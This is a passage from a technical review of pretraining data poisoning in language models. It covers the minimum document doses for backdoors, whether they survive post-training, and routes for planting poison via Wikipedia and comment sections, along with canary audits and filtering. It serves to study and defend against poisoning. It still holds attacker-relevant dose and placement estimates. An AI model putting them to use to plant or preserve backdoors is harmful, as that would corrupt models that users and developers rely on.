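Both studies chose their controls carefully, and a test for poison would need to do the same. Plantinga and colleagues also tested models whose first language was only related to the lost one, and these kept some of the same traces. Similarly, a poisoned model might relearn a backdoor faster just because it has seen the trigger word before. Comparing it with an ordinary clean twin can't rule this out, because the twin has never seen that word. A better comparison would be a model whose pretraining data contained the trigger and the planted phrase just as often, but in separate documents.

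Relearning tests also need many associations. The ranges that Zhou reports for 192 facts imply that savings varied between facts by several times the average effect, so a test with one backdoor could easily miss a trace of this size or find one by chance. The difference between the two groups had almost vanished by the 16th update, so a tester who measured only the final result of a long relearning run would find no advantage.

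### A trigger that still changed the answers

The compliance backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted left safety scores unchanged but often made answers incoherent, an effect that a test measuring only safety would miss. In one published comparison, a clean model and a poisoned one received the same request with the trigger. The clean model produced a disclaimer that it was not an expert and a referral to a professional, while the poisoned one produced a jumble of medical and legal phrases with hints of unsafe advice.

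The automatic classifier that scored the answers had only two labels, safe and unsafe, and it will usually label incoherent text that gives no usable help as safe. If 10% of answers were unsafe in both models, but the trigger made 60% of the poisoned model's answers incoherent and only 2% of the clean model's, the two models would get identical safety scores even though the trigger still had an effect. These percentages are invented because Zhang and colleagues published examples of incoherent answers but did not count them.

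This case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. The models had never reliably learned to comply, so post-training had no working backdoor to remove or hide. They had instead learned a cruder association between the trigger and disrupted text, which survived instruction tuning and DPO. A tester could have found this association with the perplexity measure used for the gibberish backdoor. A tester could also have checked whether a simple classifier could tell a poisoned model's answers with the trigger from its answers without it more easily than it could for the clean twin's answers.

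### Pretraining choices that change what post-training erases

How much a model forgets during post-training also depends on how the developer pretrained it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · d² · κ

Here d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward in that direction. Moving twice as far causes four times as much forgetting, and halving the curvature halves the forgetting. A developer can therefore reduce forgetting by ending pretraining in a flatter region of the loss.

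One way to find such a region is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which at each step makes the loss low for nearby weights as well as the current ones. For a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on code, SAM reduced the rise in pretraining loss from about 0.5 to 0.1. Using SAM for only the last 50 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model's training reduced the drop in benchmark scores by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and by 35% after instruction tuning. However, the paper's conclusion reports no improvement for a music data set. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter final period of falling learning rates also reduced forgetting in the smaller models.

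Nobody has tested whether any of this affects planted text. Watts and colleagues measured only average loss and benchmark scores, and they left preference training and reinforcement learning for later work. A flatter model might preserve planted associations along with everything else it learned.

But the approximation may not apply to rare documents. It leaves out the slope of the loss because long pretraining brings the average loss close to a minimum, where the slope is nearly zero. A few hundred documents contribute almost nothing to that average, so the loss on them can still have a steep slope. Fine-tuning could then make those documents more or less probable, depending on which way it moves the weights, and flattening the average loss wouldn't necessarily change that.

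### Do weak traces matter?

One could still argue that a trace that never appears in ordinary use is harmless. Every model gives every string some small probability, so a planted phrase that is slightly more probable than in a clean model may never reach a user. In the earlier example, the phrase had a 1 in 20 million chance of appearing after DPO. A service that received 1,000 prompts containing the trigger each day would produce the phrase about once every 55 years.

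Relearning with 18% fewer updates also wouldn't help an attacker much, because anyone who can fine-tune a model can plant a new behaviour directly, in some cases with fewer than 100 examples.

This argument is convincing for faint traces in a model that nobody trains further. It is weaker when customers fine-tune the model for innocent reasons, because they could bring back a behaviour that neither they nor the developer knew about. Training on out-of-copyright novels brought back memorized books in this way. The argument also fails if the trace is weak only in the chat format, since people who download a model can prompt it with plain text.

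It is an open question whether ordinary fine-tuning can revive a backdoor that was learned in pretraining and then suppressed by post-training. Sanderson and colleagues revived a suppressed backdoor, but it came from instruction tuning, and they used poisoned preference data to revive it. A direct test would fine-tune a model with a suppressed pretraining backdoor, and its clean twin, on the kinds of data that customers use. Some of that data should resemble the planted documents in sentence structure, because the unlearning results suggest such data is the most likely to bring the behaviour back.

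## The smallest dose that works

The figure of 250 documents is for one behaviour, measured in base models before any post-training. For a finished assistant, the relevant figure is the minimum effective dose, which is the smallest dose whose effect a tester can still distinguish from a clean model's behaviour after post-training, at a stated level of confidence. This dose depends on the planted behaviour, the stage at which the tester measures it, the success rate that counts as an effect, and the number of test prompts.

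### Two searches below 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues used their strongest backdoor, gibberish, to find the smallest dose that works. They trained models of all five sizes on 100 billion tokens, at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%, and then applied clean instruction tuning and DPO. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is 1 million planted tokens, but they saw no clear effect at 0.0001%.

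Hu and colleagues tried lower doses of their planted computer command, using the rare-string trigger and the poison that states the rule in prose. They trained one 4-billion-parameter model at each dose, also on 100 billion tokens. The table compares both searches with Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments. For the agents, the result is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 samples.

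| Planted behaviour | Documents | Tokens | Share of corpus | Stage measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, chatbots | not reported | 10 million | 0.01% | DPO | About as strong as at 0.1% |
| Gibberish, chatbots | not reported | 1 million | 0.001% | DPO | Clearly persisted |
| Gibberish, chatbots | not reported | 100,000 | 0.0001% | DPO | No clear effect |
| Command, agents | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Reinforcement learning | 20.0% |
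| Command, agents | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | Reinforcement learning | 0.8% |
| Command, agents | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Reinforcement learning | 1.4% |
| Gibberish, base models | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.0070% | Pretraining | Worked at every size |
| Gibberish, base models | 100 | 168,000 | 0.00006% to 0.0028% | Pretraining | Failed |

The lowest doses that had an effect were about 1,000,000, 500,000 and 420,000 tokens. These are within a factor of 2.4 of each other, even though the three experiments involved different models and two very different behaviours. They show that an attacker can leave a measurable effect with far less than 0.1% of a corpus of this size.

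These three studies don't show that half a million tokens is a natural threshold. Zhang and colleagues lowered the dose in tenfold steps, so their threshold could be anywhere between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues tested nothing below 500,000 tokens with this model size and trigger, so their threshold could be much lower.

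The doses also differ much more when counted in documents. The poison in the agent experiments averaged 200 tokens per document, so 500,000 tokens took 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the base-model experiments. If each planted conversation in the chatbot experiments had 300 tokens, 1 million tokens would be about 3,300 documents. It is unclear which unit matters, because none of the three teams varied document length independently of the number of documents.

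The effects at these doses also differed in strength. Souly and colleagues' backdoor raised perplexity to four times their threshold for success, while the agents produced the planted command on only 14 of 1,000 prompts. If success required producing the command on at least 10% of prompts, the smallest dose that worked in the agents' search would be 100 million tokens instead of 500,000.

### What a test of 1,000 prompts can rule out

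A test that finds nothing still leaves room for a low success rate. If the planted behaviour appears on a share r of prompts, the chance of seeing it on none of 1,000 is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.3%

With 300 prompts, the limit is about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts.

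The number of samples per prompt matters just as much. If all prompts were alike, a 1.4% chance of at least one success in 32 samples would correspond to about 0.04% per sample:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^(1/32) ≈ 0.00044

Hu and colleagues' own per-sample figures are higher because successes cluster on some prompts.

| Poison rate | Prompts with a success in 32 samples | Rate per sample if prompts were alike | Measured rate per sample |
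|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 0.70% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.025% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.044% | 0.07% |

At the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, about 22 of the 32,000 samples (0.07%) were successes, spread over 14 prompts. A test of the same model with only one sample for each of the 1,000 prompts would have had an even chance of finding no successes, and the tester might have concluded that 2,500 documents were too few.

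A tester who can read the model's probabilities doesn't have to rely on sampling. Trigger-conditional exposure would probably reveal effects at doses where sampling finds nothing.

Small counts also make it hard to compare doses. The agents' success rate was higher at 2,500 documents than at 50,000, but the rates are based on only 14 and 8 successful prompts. It would be strange for a larger dose to work less well, and the difference could be chance. If the two doses were equally effective and the successes were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

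The evidence that these low doses had some effect is much stronger. Neither model produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. If the trigger made no difference, the chance that all 14 of one model's successes would occur with the trigger is about 1 in 16,000, and the chance for all 8 of the other's is 1 in 256. The comparison without the trigger is necessary because some agents with the 0.1% dose produced the command on up to 1.0% of prompts that lacked it.

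### One model is not a dose

Testing a model on more prompts gives a better estimate of how that model behaves, but it doesn't show how another model trained on the same dose would behave. Three runs at the 0.1% dose had final success rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%, and Hu and colleagues started their search from the 20.0% run. Compared with that run, reducing the dose to 0.01% appears to weaken the backdoor 25-fold. The reduction is 13-fold compared with the average of the three runs and less than fivefold compared with the weakest.

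Hu and colleagues trained one 1.7-billion-parameter agent on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 planted documents, and its final success rate was 20.8%. Their three agents of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, with about ten times as many planted documents, reached only 0.3% to 9.4%. The smaller corpus may have raised the rate, but poison also made up a smaller share of it, so variation between runs is the more likely explanation.

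The number of successful runs limits how reliable a dose can be shown to be. If a dose works in all of m runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 0.05^(1/m). This lower bound is 5% for one run and 37% for three. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in 24 models and all 24 learned the backdoor, so the bound is 88% if the chance of success was the same at every model size. Their result is much better evidence of a reliable dose than the single agent with 2,500 documents, although it concerns an easier behaviour at an earlier stage.

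### When the clean model also shows the behaviour

A clean model will almost never produce an attacker's exact command, so even a few successes are informative. Preferences are harder to test because a clean model also has to favour one side or the other.

Graf and colleagues planted preferences between well-known competitors at three poison rates, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, then applied clean instruction tuning. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model favoured the planted side than a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of competitors.

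| Parameters | Poison rate | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

For the largest model, a dose of 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens, close to the lowest doses in the other experiments. It shifted the base model's preferences by 11 points, but instruction tuning removed most of the shift. A dose 100 times larger left almost the same small shift after tuning. A minimum dose estimated from the base model would therefore be misleading for the assistant, and planting more text would not necessarily help the attacker.

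The remainder might not even be real. The researchers tested each pair of competitors with 20 held-out questions and published no error ranges. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two rates near 50%, at 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

questions per model ≈ 3.9 / d²

Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points requires about 9,800 independent questions for each model. Asking both models the same questions reduces this number, but variation between training runs increases it.

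Larger models kept less of their planted preference through instruction tuning, whereas larger agents showed the planted command more often. The smallest model kept about 40% of the preference, and the two largest kept less than 15%. This may be because ordinary text and instruction data also discuss well-known products, while no clean text mentions the agents' trigger. The models were also smaller than the agents and tuned on different data, so the cause remains unclear. Whatever the cause, the minimum dose may not fall for every behaviour as models grow.

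### Extrapolating to 15 trillion tokens

Developers train current models on far more text than any of these experiments used. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times the size of Olmo 3's, the estimated dose needed depends almost entirely on the rule used to extrapolate.

| Rule | Starting point | Planted tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 0.001% of the corpus | 150 million |
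| Square root of corpus size | 420,000 tokens in 260 billion | 3.2 million |
| Constant count | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 |

At 1,680 tokens per document, the highest figure is about 89,000 documents and the lowest is 250, a 357-fold difference. If the number of documents needed stays the same as the corpus grows, the planted text would make up only 0.0000028% of the corpus.

The constant-share figure is probably too high for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues used the same corpus size throughout, so their search can't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues found no sign that the number of documents had to grow in proportion to the corpus. But applying a constant count to 15 trillion tokens is a large extrapolation. Their corpora covered a 43-fold range, from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 58 times larger than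 the largest. The square-root rule fits their final outcomes, but fits their learning curves less easily. It is included to show how much even a modest dependence on corpus size would increase the number of documents needed.

### Can 250 documents poison any deployed model?

The 250-document result is easy to stretch into a claim that 250 documents can poison any deployed model. That claim needs several further premises.

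The number needed has to stay constant well above 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. This is plausible if the effect of model size keeps offsetting the effect of corpus size, but many deployed models train on far more tokens per parameter than the models tested, which could raise the number.

The backdoor also has to survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not test for gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor survived post-training at 1 million tokens but had no clear effect at 100,000. They tested no amount in between, so it is only a reasonable guess that a gibberish backdoor would survive at the 420,000 tokens in question.

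The weakest premise is that 250 documents are also enough for more difficult behaviours. Hu and colleagues tested that number in five further agents, covering three model sizes and both triggers, and trained each size on its own roughly compute-optimal corpus. None of the five produced the planted command after post-training. With 2,500 documents, two agents with the ordinary-text trigger produced the command on 0.0% of prompts, and a 600-million-parameter agent with the rare-string trigger produced it on 0.1%.

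These failures don't directly contradict Souly and colleagues. The agents' documents were shorter, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens, fewer than the 168,000 that failed to plant gibberish. Each setting was also run only once, and five failures in five runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%, even if the settings were equivalent. But the failures show that the number of documents alone doesn't sufficiently describe a dose.

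Other experiments also suggest that the dose needed differs greatly between behaviours. The compliance backdoor in the chatbots failed at 100 million tokens, 100 times the dose at which gibberish persisted. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 fine-tuning examples to plant an unauthorized agent action, but they required a 90% success rate. None of the pretrained agents with the rare-string trigger would meet that standard at any dose.

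The same dose can succeed at different rates even for two simple behaviours. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested an older image model with 1,000 poisoned images in a data set of about 400 million. The poison made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong category 60% of the time. The same number of poisoned images succeeded more than 90% of the time against a filter for explicit images.

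The experiments support only the narrower claim that 250 poisoned documents of about 1,680 tokens each reliably taught base models of up to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger.

### How much text an attacker can place

A small minimum dose matters only if someone can get that much text into the training data. Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and many developers train on it. Volunteers remove most bad edits, but Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and an edit present when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently.

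Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated from 18 months of past edits that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the articles in one copy of English Wikipedia. They made no harmful edits themselves. Editing limits and bans would probably keep the share lower in practice, but the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts could raise it.

Zhang and colleagues converted this into a share of the data used for the original OLMo models. They put Wikipedia at 4.3% of that corpus, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.27% of the total, well above the 0.1% in their main experiments. This assumes that planted text replaces each altered article entirely. Adding a few sentences to each article would give a much smaller share, and an article of pure gibberish would probably not last as long as an ordinary bad edit.

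Wikipedia is also a much smaller part of newer corpora. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be only 0.0044% of the documents. But English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles, and 6.5% of them is still roughly 450,000. If the number of documents needed is constant, that is far more than the required 250. If the share needed is constant, a 15-trillion-token corpus would require 150 million planted tokens, or more than 300 in each of those articles.

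Comment sections offer a wider but less certain route. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A crawled page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | about 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages, most of them without a comment section, to get 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus. The researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it achievable with automated posting. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, so they could not measure how many a site's own defences would block. Their first step also counts every page with a comment section, although only about 23% of such pages in their platform survey accepted comments without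 an account. If an attacker could use only those, it would take about 820,000 attempts.

But 250 pages with a poisoned comment contain much less poisoned text than the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only 12,500 tokens. Matching 420,000 tokens would take 8,400 comments in the final corpus, and an attacker would have to try to comment on about 6.5 million pages to get them there. For 150 million tokens, the attacker would have to try about 2.3 billion pages. Poisoning through comment sections therefore looks realistic if the required dose is a constant count, but unlikely for a single attacker if it is a constant share of the corpus.

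Graf and colleagues also found that online advertisements were useless for planting poisoned text. More than a million advertising slots in stored web pages contained no text advertisements, because browsers load the content separately. Rewording comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve the comments' survival either.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite noisy web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned documents this way, the gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2% of them, while a planted claim that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%. At those rates, an attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents to have 250 left after rewriting, but only about 380 documents containing the claim. Rewriting therefore removes almost all of the gibberish backdoor, the behaviour with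 the best evidence for a small dose. None of these experiments shows that 250 documents are enough to plant a claim that survives post-training.

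## Auditing a model for planted content

Auditors may want to know how easily a training pipeline absorbs poison, or whether a finished model already contains undisclosed poison. To study a pipeline, a developer can plant harmless text with a known trigger, dose and intended behaviour, then measure what remains after training. An auditor searching a finished model for poison knows none of these details, and the available methods are much weaker.

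### Harmless backdoors in a large training run

Zhang and colleagues propose planting harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, building on suggestions in the 2023 report on PaLM 2, a Google language model, and in a 2024 survey of open problems in AI safety. The main attraction is that this would measure the effects of poisoning at full scale. Estimates of the dose of poisoned text needed in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens differ more than 300-fold, depending on the rule used to extrapolate from small experiments. A developer who planted one backdoor at several doses in a run of that size could rule out much of this range. The extra cost would be small because the developer is already paying for the run.

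An audit of this kind could combine methods from several of the studies described so far:

1. Choose several kinds of association. A trigger linked to a random phrase gives a sensitive exposure reading. An invented fact tests knowledge, a preference between two invented products tests poison without a trigger, and a language switch tests behaviour with no fixed wording.
2. Write the documents in both of the ways that Hu and colleagues tried, as prose that states a rule and as examples that follow it.
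3. Draw the phrases and preferred products at random. Then randomly assign each item to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, as Wei and colleagues did with their texts. Items with no copies are the controls.
4. Search the corpus for accidental matches and remove them. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of their corpus.
5. Insert the copies at random positions. Wei and colleagues placed each text between two existing documents, never split one across two training sequences and put at most one in any sequence.
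6. Train a clean baseline in the same way, at least for a smaller model.
7. Before training starts, fix the measures, the number of samples per prompt and the thresholds that will count as an effect.
8. Measure every item after pretraining, midtraining, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in both plain text and chat layout.

The number of items at each copy count determines how small an effect the developer can detect. Without any memorization, exposures have a standard deviation of about 1.44 bits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mean exposure at 95% confidence, with n planted items and 1,000 controls, the rise must be at least about

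2.8 · 1.44 · √(1/n + 1/1,000)

The table applies this to an invented audit with trigger-and-phrase canaries.

| Copies of each item | Items | Planted documents | Smallest detectable rise in mean exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | controls |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 bits |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.22 bits |
| 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 0.31 bits |
| 64 | 100 | 6,400 | 0.42 bits |
| 256 | 50 | 12,800 | 0.59 bits |

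At 200 tokens each, the 25,400 documents would contain about 5 million tokens, or 0.00009% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. That share is small enough that the developer could include several kinds of association.

Thresholds need to allow for the number of comparisons. Five copy counts measured after five stages give 25 comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each comparison can have only a 0.2% risk, which makes the smallest detectable rises about 40% larger.

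Developers can't tell from one training run how much another would differ, and training a second version of a very large model without the poisoned text would require another full run. Most developers would have to rely on the held-out items, supported by comparisons between smaller models trained with and without the poisoned text.

The developer also has to decide where in the pipeline to insert the text. Inserting documents after filtering and deduplication shows how well the model learns what it trains on, while inserting them into the raw data also shows how many pass those two steps. A developer who inserts them into the raw data should count how many remain, because otherwise a weak result could mean either that the filters removed them or that the model forgot them.

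### What developers have planted so far

Developers have published few audits of this kind. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, Google measured how well PaLM 2 could reproduce canaries inserted into its training data. In its reports on the later models Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, Google instead measured how well the models could reproduce passages sampled from the training data, either exactly or approximately. These later tests cover natural text, but a sampled passage has no random secret and no held-out counterpart, so a model might complete it because the passage is predictable or because similar text occurs elsewhere.

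*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example of planted material in a large open training run. The team trained Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They added synthetic text to the pretraining data for research on poisoning and memorization, and released that text as a separate data set. They also released intermediate versions of the models, so outside researchers can follow the effects of the planted text through training.

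The Apertus models are an unusual test case because they were trained with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss. The model never learns to predict those tokens, so it has trouble reproducing a whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the objective strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of text that appeared 128 times. It might do less against poison that expresses one rule in many wordings, because a token left out of the loss in one document could still count toward it in another. Low verbatim recall therefore isn't enough to show that the models resist poisoning.

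Gaperon's developers also planted harmless language-switching triggers. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) point out in *Train Once, Answer All* that open training runs hardly ever include such controlled experiments, and name Apertus as an exception. They suspect that developers worry about damaging the model.

### Ten experiments in one run

To test whether this worry is justified, Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments at once. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 210 billion tokens, and trained other models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The original OLMo-2-1B had trained on the same data in the same order without the experiments, so it could serve as the clean baseline without another training run.

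The experiments barely affected the model's general ability. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the original model scored 55.51% and the retrained one 55.15%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two models' errors on unseen text were also nearly the same throughout training.

One experiment repeated two of the backdoors from Zhang and colleagues, gibberish and prompt repetition, with about 0.11% of the tokens poisoned. With the trigger, the retrained model output a significantly larger share of its prompt, and the attack worked even in the 179-million-parameter model. The results confirm that the backdoor can work in a training run shared with other experiments, but they come from pretrained models, so they don't test whether it persists through post-training.

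In another replication, the retrained model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although its training data never contained them in that exact form. Completing a passage verbatim therefore doesn't prove that the model trained on that exact passage, which is why an audit needs random secrets.

A further experiment adjusted how often a set of invented facts appeared in the data during training. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts, then raised or lowered their frequency in the upcoming data to keep that probability near a target. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly. A developer could use this approach to estimate how often planted text must appear to hold an association at a chosen strength, which might take fewer runs than testing fixed frequencies one at a time.

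### Testing for interference

Combining experiments is valid only if they don't affect each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if each outcome has the same distribution whether its experiment runs alone or alongside any of the others. Checking this directly would mean pretraining a model for every combination, so they developed a cheaper method, continual pretraining dependence testing:

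1. Take an intermediate version of the model and train it briefly with the data from one experiment, at a high dose of about 1% of the training text.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just the one whose data went in.
3. Repeat this for every experiment, starting from the same version each time.
4. Do it once more with the data from all the experiments together.

The results form a table in which each row shows which data went in and each column shows an outcome. If experiments A and B are independent, training on A's data should leave B's outcome unchanged. Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the method on benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interference. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, although the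 method did not suit the one on word-for-word completion.

Canaries can interfere with each other in a way that most of this table would not detect. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, canaries with four copies each had a median exposure of 3.36. When the data also included other canaries with more copies, that median rose to 13.29, the highest possible value. Training on the other canaries alone can't teach the model the codes in the four-copy canaries, so the median exposure of those codes would presumably stay at 1, the level expected by chance.

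| Data in training | Median exposure of the four-copy canaries |
|---|---|
| No canaries | 1 (expected by chance) |
| Only the other canaries | 1 (expected by chance) |
| Only the four-copy canaries | 3.36 |
| Both | 13.29 |

A tester who compared only the first two rows would conclude that there was no interference, because the problem appears only when comparing the last two. Bordt and Pawelczyk made a similar comparison between experiments when they trained on all the data together, but that comparison can't reveal interference between canaries within one experiment.

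Wei and colleagues saw little interference among texts of very different kinds, but the canaries in the OpenAI study all shared one format. The frequent canaries may have taught the model to link names to codes in general, which would have made the rarer codes easier to learn. If so, an auditor could reduce this effect by using a different format for each copy count, or measure it by training a smaller model with only the rare canaries.

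### Choosing a sensitive canary

The type of canary affects how much memorization an auditor can detect. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared canaries made of random tokens, rare tokens and tokens selected with a model's help. As in earlier work, the model memorized the rare tokens most easily and the random ones least easily. Increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured risk for the rare-token canaries.

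For text that appears only once, a Gaussian watermark was even more sensitive. The training program adds random noise to the numerical representation of some training tokens. Later, the auditor computes how a further update on the clean text would change this representation and checks whether the change lines up with the original noise. Watermarked text was easier to detect if it appeared late in training than if it appeared early. Ordinary text without a canary gave no usable signal after one appearance when the team tested it by its probability alone.

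Only someone who controls the training program can add such a watermark, so an attacker could not plant one by publishing text. The watermark can show that a single document left a trace in the model, but not that the document could change the model's behaviour. Rare-token canaries are closer to real poison, but some poison uses ordinary words, so its effect competes with that of clean text containing the same words.

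Wei and colleagues tested how well several membership inference methods could recognize their inserted texts. One method, MinK%++, focuses on the tokens the model found hardest to predict and adjusts for how probable the alternatives were at each position. The table shows how often MinK%++ ranked an inserted text above a held-back one in random pairs, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

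| Text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from unpopular books | 54.5% | 62.0% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| Biographies | 57.1% | 68.6% | 89.2% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Test questions | 58.0% | 73.1% | 94.3% | 99.4% | 98.6% |

At four copies, MinK%++ detected test questions 73% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple comparison of average probability. The simple method was better at high copy counts, where it reached 100%. An auditor should therefore choose a method in advance for the copy count being studied, instead of reporting whichever gives the best result.

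A membership inference success rate of 54.5% is too low to show whether one document was in the training data, but it can be convincing evidence about a large group of documents. With n inserted and n held-back texts, the rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(1/(6n)). An auditor needs about 650 texts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 54.5% at 95% confidence. Developers who plant their own canaries can easily provide this many. Membership inference can't help find unknown poison, because the auditor must already have the text.

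### How the setup changes the reading

An exposure value depends on the audit's setup as well as the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied one feature at a time while fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions. They used four-digit codes as canaries and always hid the code during the test.

| Copies | Training condition | Median exposure, out of 13.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Code visible in the prompt | below 1.2 |
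| 16 | Code hidden from the prompt | 13.29 |
| 8 | All copies early, constant learning rate | 3.68 |
| 8 | All copies late, constant learning rate | 13.29 |
| 8 | All copies early, falling learning rate | 8.76 |
| 8 | All copies late, falling learning rate | 1.32 |

The first two rows show the effect of context. If the prompt contains the code, the model can produce the right answer by copying it, without associating the code with the customer. When the researchers replaced the code in the prompt with another, the model copied the replacement every time. They also tried encoded versions of the code, and harder encodings generally led to more memorization.

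This effect could be weaker in pretraining. Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model only on the answer, while pretraining also trains it on the text that would be the prompt, so the model also has to predict the code the first time it appears. An auditor should still put a secret only once in each document. The model can copy later mentions from the first, so they would add to the apparent dose without teaching the model as much.

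Canary copies seen late in training were memorized best under a constant learning rate and worst under a falling one. In one of the image-reading models, two copies spaced further apart gave higher exposure, even when the final copy stayed in the same position. The researchers therefore advise auditors to report the canaries' positions, the learning-rate schedule and the delay before the test, and to check whether the conclusion holds for other plausible choices.

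All of these experiments used fine-tuning and synthetic codes, so the same exposure values shouldn't be expected in pretraining. Schwarzschild and colleagues make no claim about absolute levels of risk. The results do show that a finding of "no effect at eight copies" depends on the experimental setup as well as the model, so the finding is incomplete unless the setup is stated.

### Canaries compared with deliberate poison

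A model may forget even a well-designed canary more easily than poison. Canaries usually follow a simple template, while an attacker can test different kinds of text on small open models and publish the kind that lasts longest. In the agents trained by Hu and colleagues, poison that stated the rule worked far better than the same amount of poison that gave examples of it, so a developer who planted only examples would have greatly underestimated the risk.

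A harmless canary can also overstate the risk, because safety training may suppress compliance with harmful requests, but there is no reason to expect it to suppress a planted switch to German. A low or high reading for one harmless behaviour therefore can't be assumed to hold for all harmful ones. The most informative canaries would copy the form and trigger type of the most persistent published attacks but replace the harmful action with a harmless one.

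### Filtering out unknown poison

Developers who suspect undisclosed poison can look for it in the data before training. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for improbable text may catch the gibberish they planted, and a filter for toxic text may catch their examples of compliance with harmful requests. But planted preferences and repeated prompts are ordinary English, so they would probably pass most filters. The developers of the original OLMo models also didn't apply their toxicity filter to Wikipedia.

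Small effective doses make filtering harder because a few survivors may be enough. Suppose 250 documents are sufficient and an attacker gets N documents into the raw data. To leave fewer than 250, a filter has to remove more than

1 − 250/N

of them. That is 90% of 2,500 documents, 99% of 25,000 and 99.9% of 250,000. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need to be nearly perfect for this reason. Their most effective poison also contained neither a rare string nor a recognizable chat format, which leaves a filter little to detect.

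False alarms matter less when removing poison than when identifying it. Suppose a filter catches 99% of 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In a corpus of 3.87 billion documents, it would remove all but two or three of the poisoned documents, along with about 3.9 million clean ones. The developer could do without the clean documents, and the filter might stop an attack. But the developer might never learn of the attack, because only about one flagged document in 16,000 would be poisoned, and a person reading one a minute, day and night, would need more than seven years to check them all.

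### Recovering a trigger from the model

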